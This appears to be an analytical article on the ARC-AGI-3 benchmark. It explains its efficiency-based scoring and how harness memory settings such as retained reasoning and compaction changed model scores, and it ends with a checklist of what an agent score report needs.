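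The designers also tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can bounce off each other. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them solved every level.

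There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, but they are the only ones most outside researchers can use. *Schema* (2026), for example, used the public set's 183 levels to test an agent that writes programs to model unfamiliar worlds.

### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. If the agent completes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, it earns

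$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline comes from a fairly efficient player, such as the third-best of five who finished the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% on that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores 25%.

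These percentages are therefore not success rates, and we can't compare them directly with ALFWorld scores. OpenAI estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set, so 100% is not the score of a typical person.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it has no penalty for thinking time or internal computation.

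To limit costs, the organizers stop an agent that takes more than five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. They argue that this makes a negligible difference, since finishing so slowly would earn at most about 4% for that level. But if the cutoff ends the whole game, the agent also loses its chance at the later levels. For example, an agent stopped on level 2 of five might have understood the game by level 3, and playing levels 3 to 5 at the baseline pace would have earned it another 80% of the game's score.

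### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics. When they read its attempts, they found two problems with the official harness.

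The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the history holds at most 42 full grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game. An agent could therefore lose its record of the start of a level before finishing it, even if it played as efficiently as a person.

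OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available at later turns, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July, but the first score is from the public games and the second is from the semi-private ones. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had improved both scores by the same proportion, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, which is below Opus 5's score.

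### The connection to ReAct

A ReAct agent's thoughts stay in its context for every later step. Let $r_t$ be the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_{t+1}$ the next observation. The context then grows like this:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, r_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasons before acting, but it does so in hidden text that is separate from its reply. The official harness kept only $n_t$, the notes in the visible reply:

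$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, n_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The model lost its hidden reasoning after each turn, so a plan for the next ten moves disappeared after the first move unless the model had copied it into its notes. The instructions at launch said "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn" but didn't mention this loss.

In this respect, the harness undid part of what ReAct had added. Keeping every thought can also cause mistakes, like the ReAct-IM agent's about the dirty knife, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that the benefits were much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol.

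### The September comparison

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both, and the table adds the original ReAct agent for comparison.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter | ReAct on ALFWorld, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes or thoughts in the visible reply | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hidden reasoning | Discarded | Kept | None |
| Long histories | Oldest part dropped (as of July) | Summarized | Kept in full |
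| Can outsiders read everything that carries over? | Yes | No | Yes |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it with both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the total cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
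|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The adapter raised the score at every effort level, by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own experiment because the organizers ran the test on games that aren't public. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Each of the 55 games counts for 1.8 points, so most of the differences in that column are smaller than one game.

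The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

It's unclear whether the adapter's retained reasoning or its compaction helped more, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI published separate scores for them. The score rose by 61 points even with reasoning effort set to "none". If GPT-6 Astra did no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to keep, and the gain must have come from its handling of the history. But *System1-Arena* reports that Astra's reasoning couldn't be turned off, so the setting may only have reduced it.

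Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra's score came from an adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard harness. When both used the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher. Switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37 points. We don't know what GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored on the same games with an adapter, so this calculation isn't a general way to divide a score between model and harness.

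### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal harness for all providers allows a fair comparison between models. The organizers also believe that a generally intelligent system should be able to approach a new task without special software, as their human testers did.

The organizers mainly worry that a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The extreme case is a program that the organizers published themselves. It scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so the entire score comes from the harness.

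In a less extreme example, the organizers commissioned harnesses that researchers developed using three public games, then tested them on the other games. With one of these, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The organizers conclude that such a harness doesn't reliably help with unfamiliar games.

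They also take the 97.1% as evidence that the model could perceive the grid well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagrees, arguing that perception rather than planning determines ARC-AGI-3 scores. The harness also controls how the grid is presented, and on MiniHack a different text format raised Astra's score by 20 points.

### The case for keeping the model's reasoning

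The strongest objection to the standard harness is that it may measure how much a model forgets rather than how well it plans. The people who set the human baseline could remember their plans from one move to the next, while the model has only its notes. Migdał and Grabowski had a similar concern about *Baba Is You* and switched harnesses for the harder levels.

A common harness can also favor some models over others. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

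Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The provider adapter is on the permitted side of that line because it gives the model no facts about the games. So when Astra fails with the standard harness but succeeds with the adapter, an inability to plan probably doesn't explain the failure. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether a model can work out unknown rules and plan with them.

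The standard score measures that ability together with the ability to take good notes. Astra's notes were very compact. One was "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means it was carrying nothing. Good notes are useful in long tasks, and people can read them, unlike the hidden state that the adapter preserves.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This resembles LLM-DP, which leaves the search for a plan to a solver, except that Astra wrote the solver itself. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

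### Results at the end of 2026

ARC Prize published its results for the year on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only a standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It is almost certainly an adapter score, since Fable's standard score was much lower.

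| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |

Fable 5.2 scores highest with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with an adapter. The adapter scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish these models well, but the standard scores differ by up to 31 points. That is a practical reason to keep the standard harness, even if it understates what the models can do.

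An adapter score near 100% also doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds the human baseline. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) cautions that such efficiency is evidence about behavior and doesn't establish that a model formed or revised the same hypotheses as a person.

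Systems built for the benchmark can also score well. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, but the competition used different games and strictly limited computing power. The winning paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, took another approach to memory, using a harness that keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did and lets the model search it with code.

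Some new models do poorly on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on it, compared with 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static grid puzzles. Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that can infer a rule from worked examples evidently can't always discover one through action. But without knowing which harness was used, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to forgetting.

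### What should a report of an agent's score include?

ARC Prize records the model's name, reasoning level and token limits for each test, and publishes the outputs, durations and costs. A reader needs several other details to interpret a score:

| Detail | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% |
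| Harness | Tools, observation format, command format and any list of valid commands | GPT-4o scored 0% on ALFWorld when the game couldn't interpret its commands |
| Memory | What carries over between turns and episodes, and what happens to long histories | Two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
| Exemplars | How many, and whether they match the task | Older models almost always failed on ALFWorld when both exemplars came from another task type |
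| Test set | Which tasks, how many, and whether they are public | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones |
| Step limit | The number of actions allowed, and whether reaching it ends the level or the whole game | One slow level could cost an agent all the later ones |
| Scoring | The formula and the number of attempts | Completing every level can earn 25% or 100% |
| Cost | Total cost, including failed attempts | GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost more than its best adapter run |

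Even with a complete description, researchers can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's unless they run at least two models with each of two harnesses on the same tasks. If both models gain about the same amount from the better harness, comparing them with either harness is reasonably safe. If their gains differ as much as Fable 5.2's and Gemini 4 Argon's did, no single ranking of the models holds for both harnesses.
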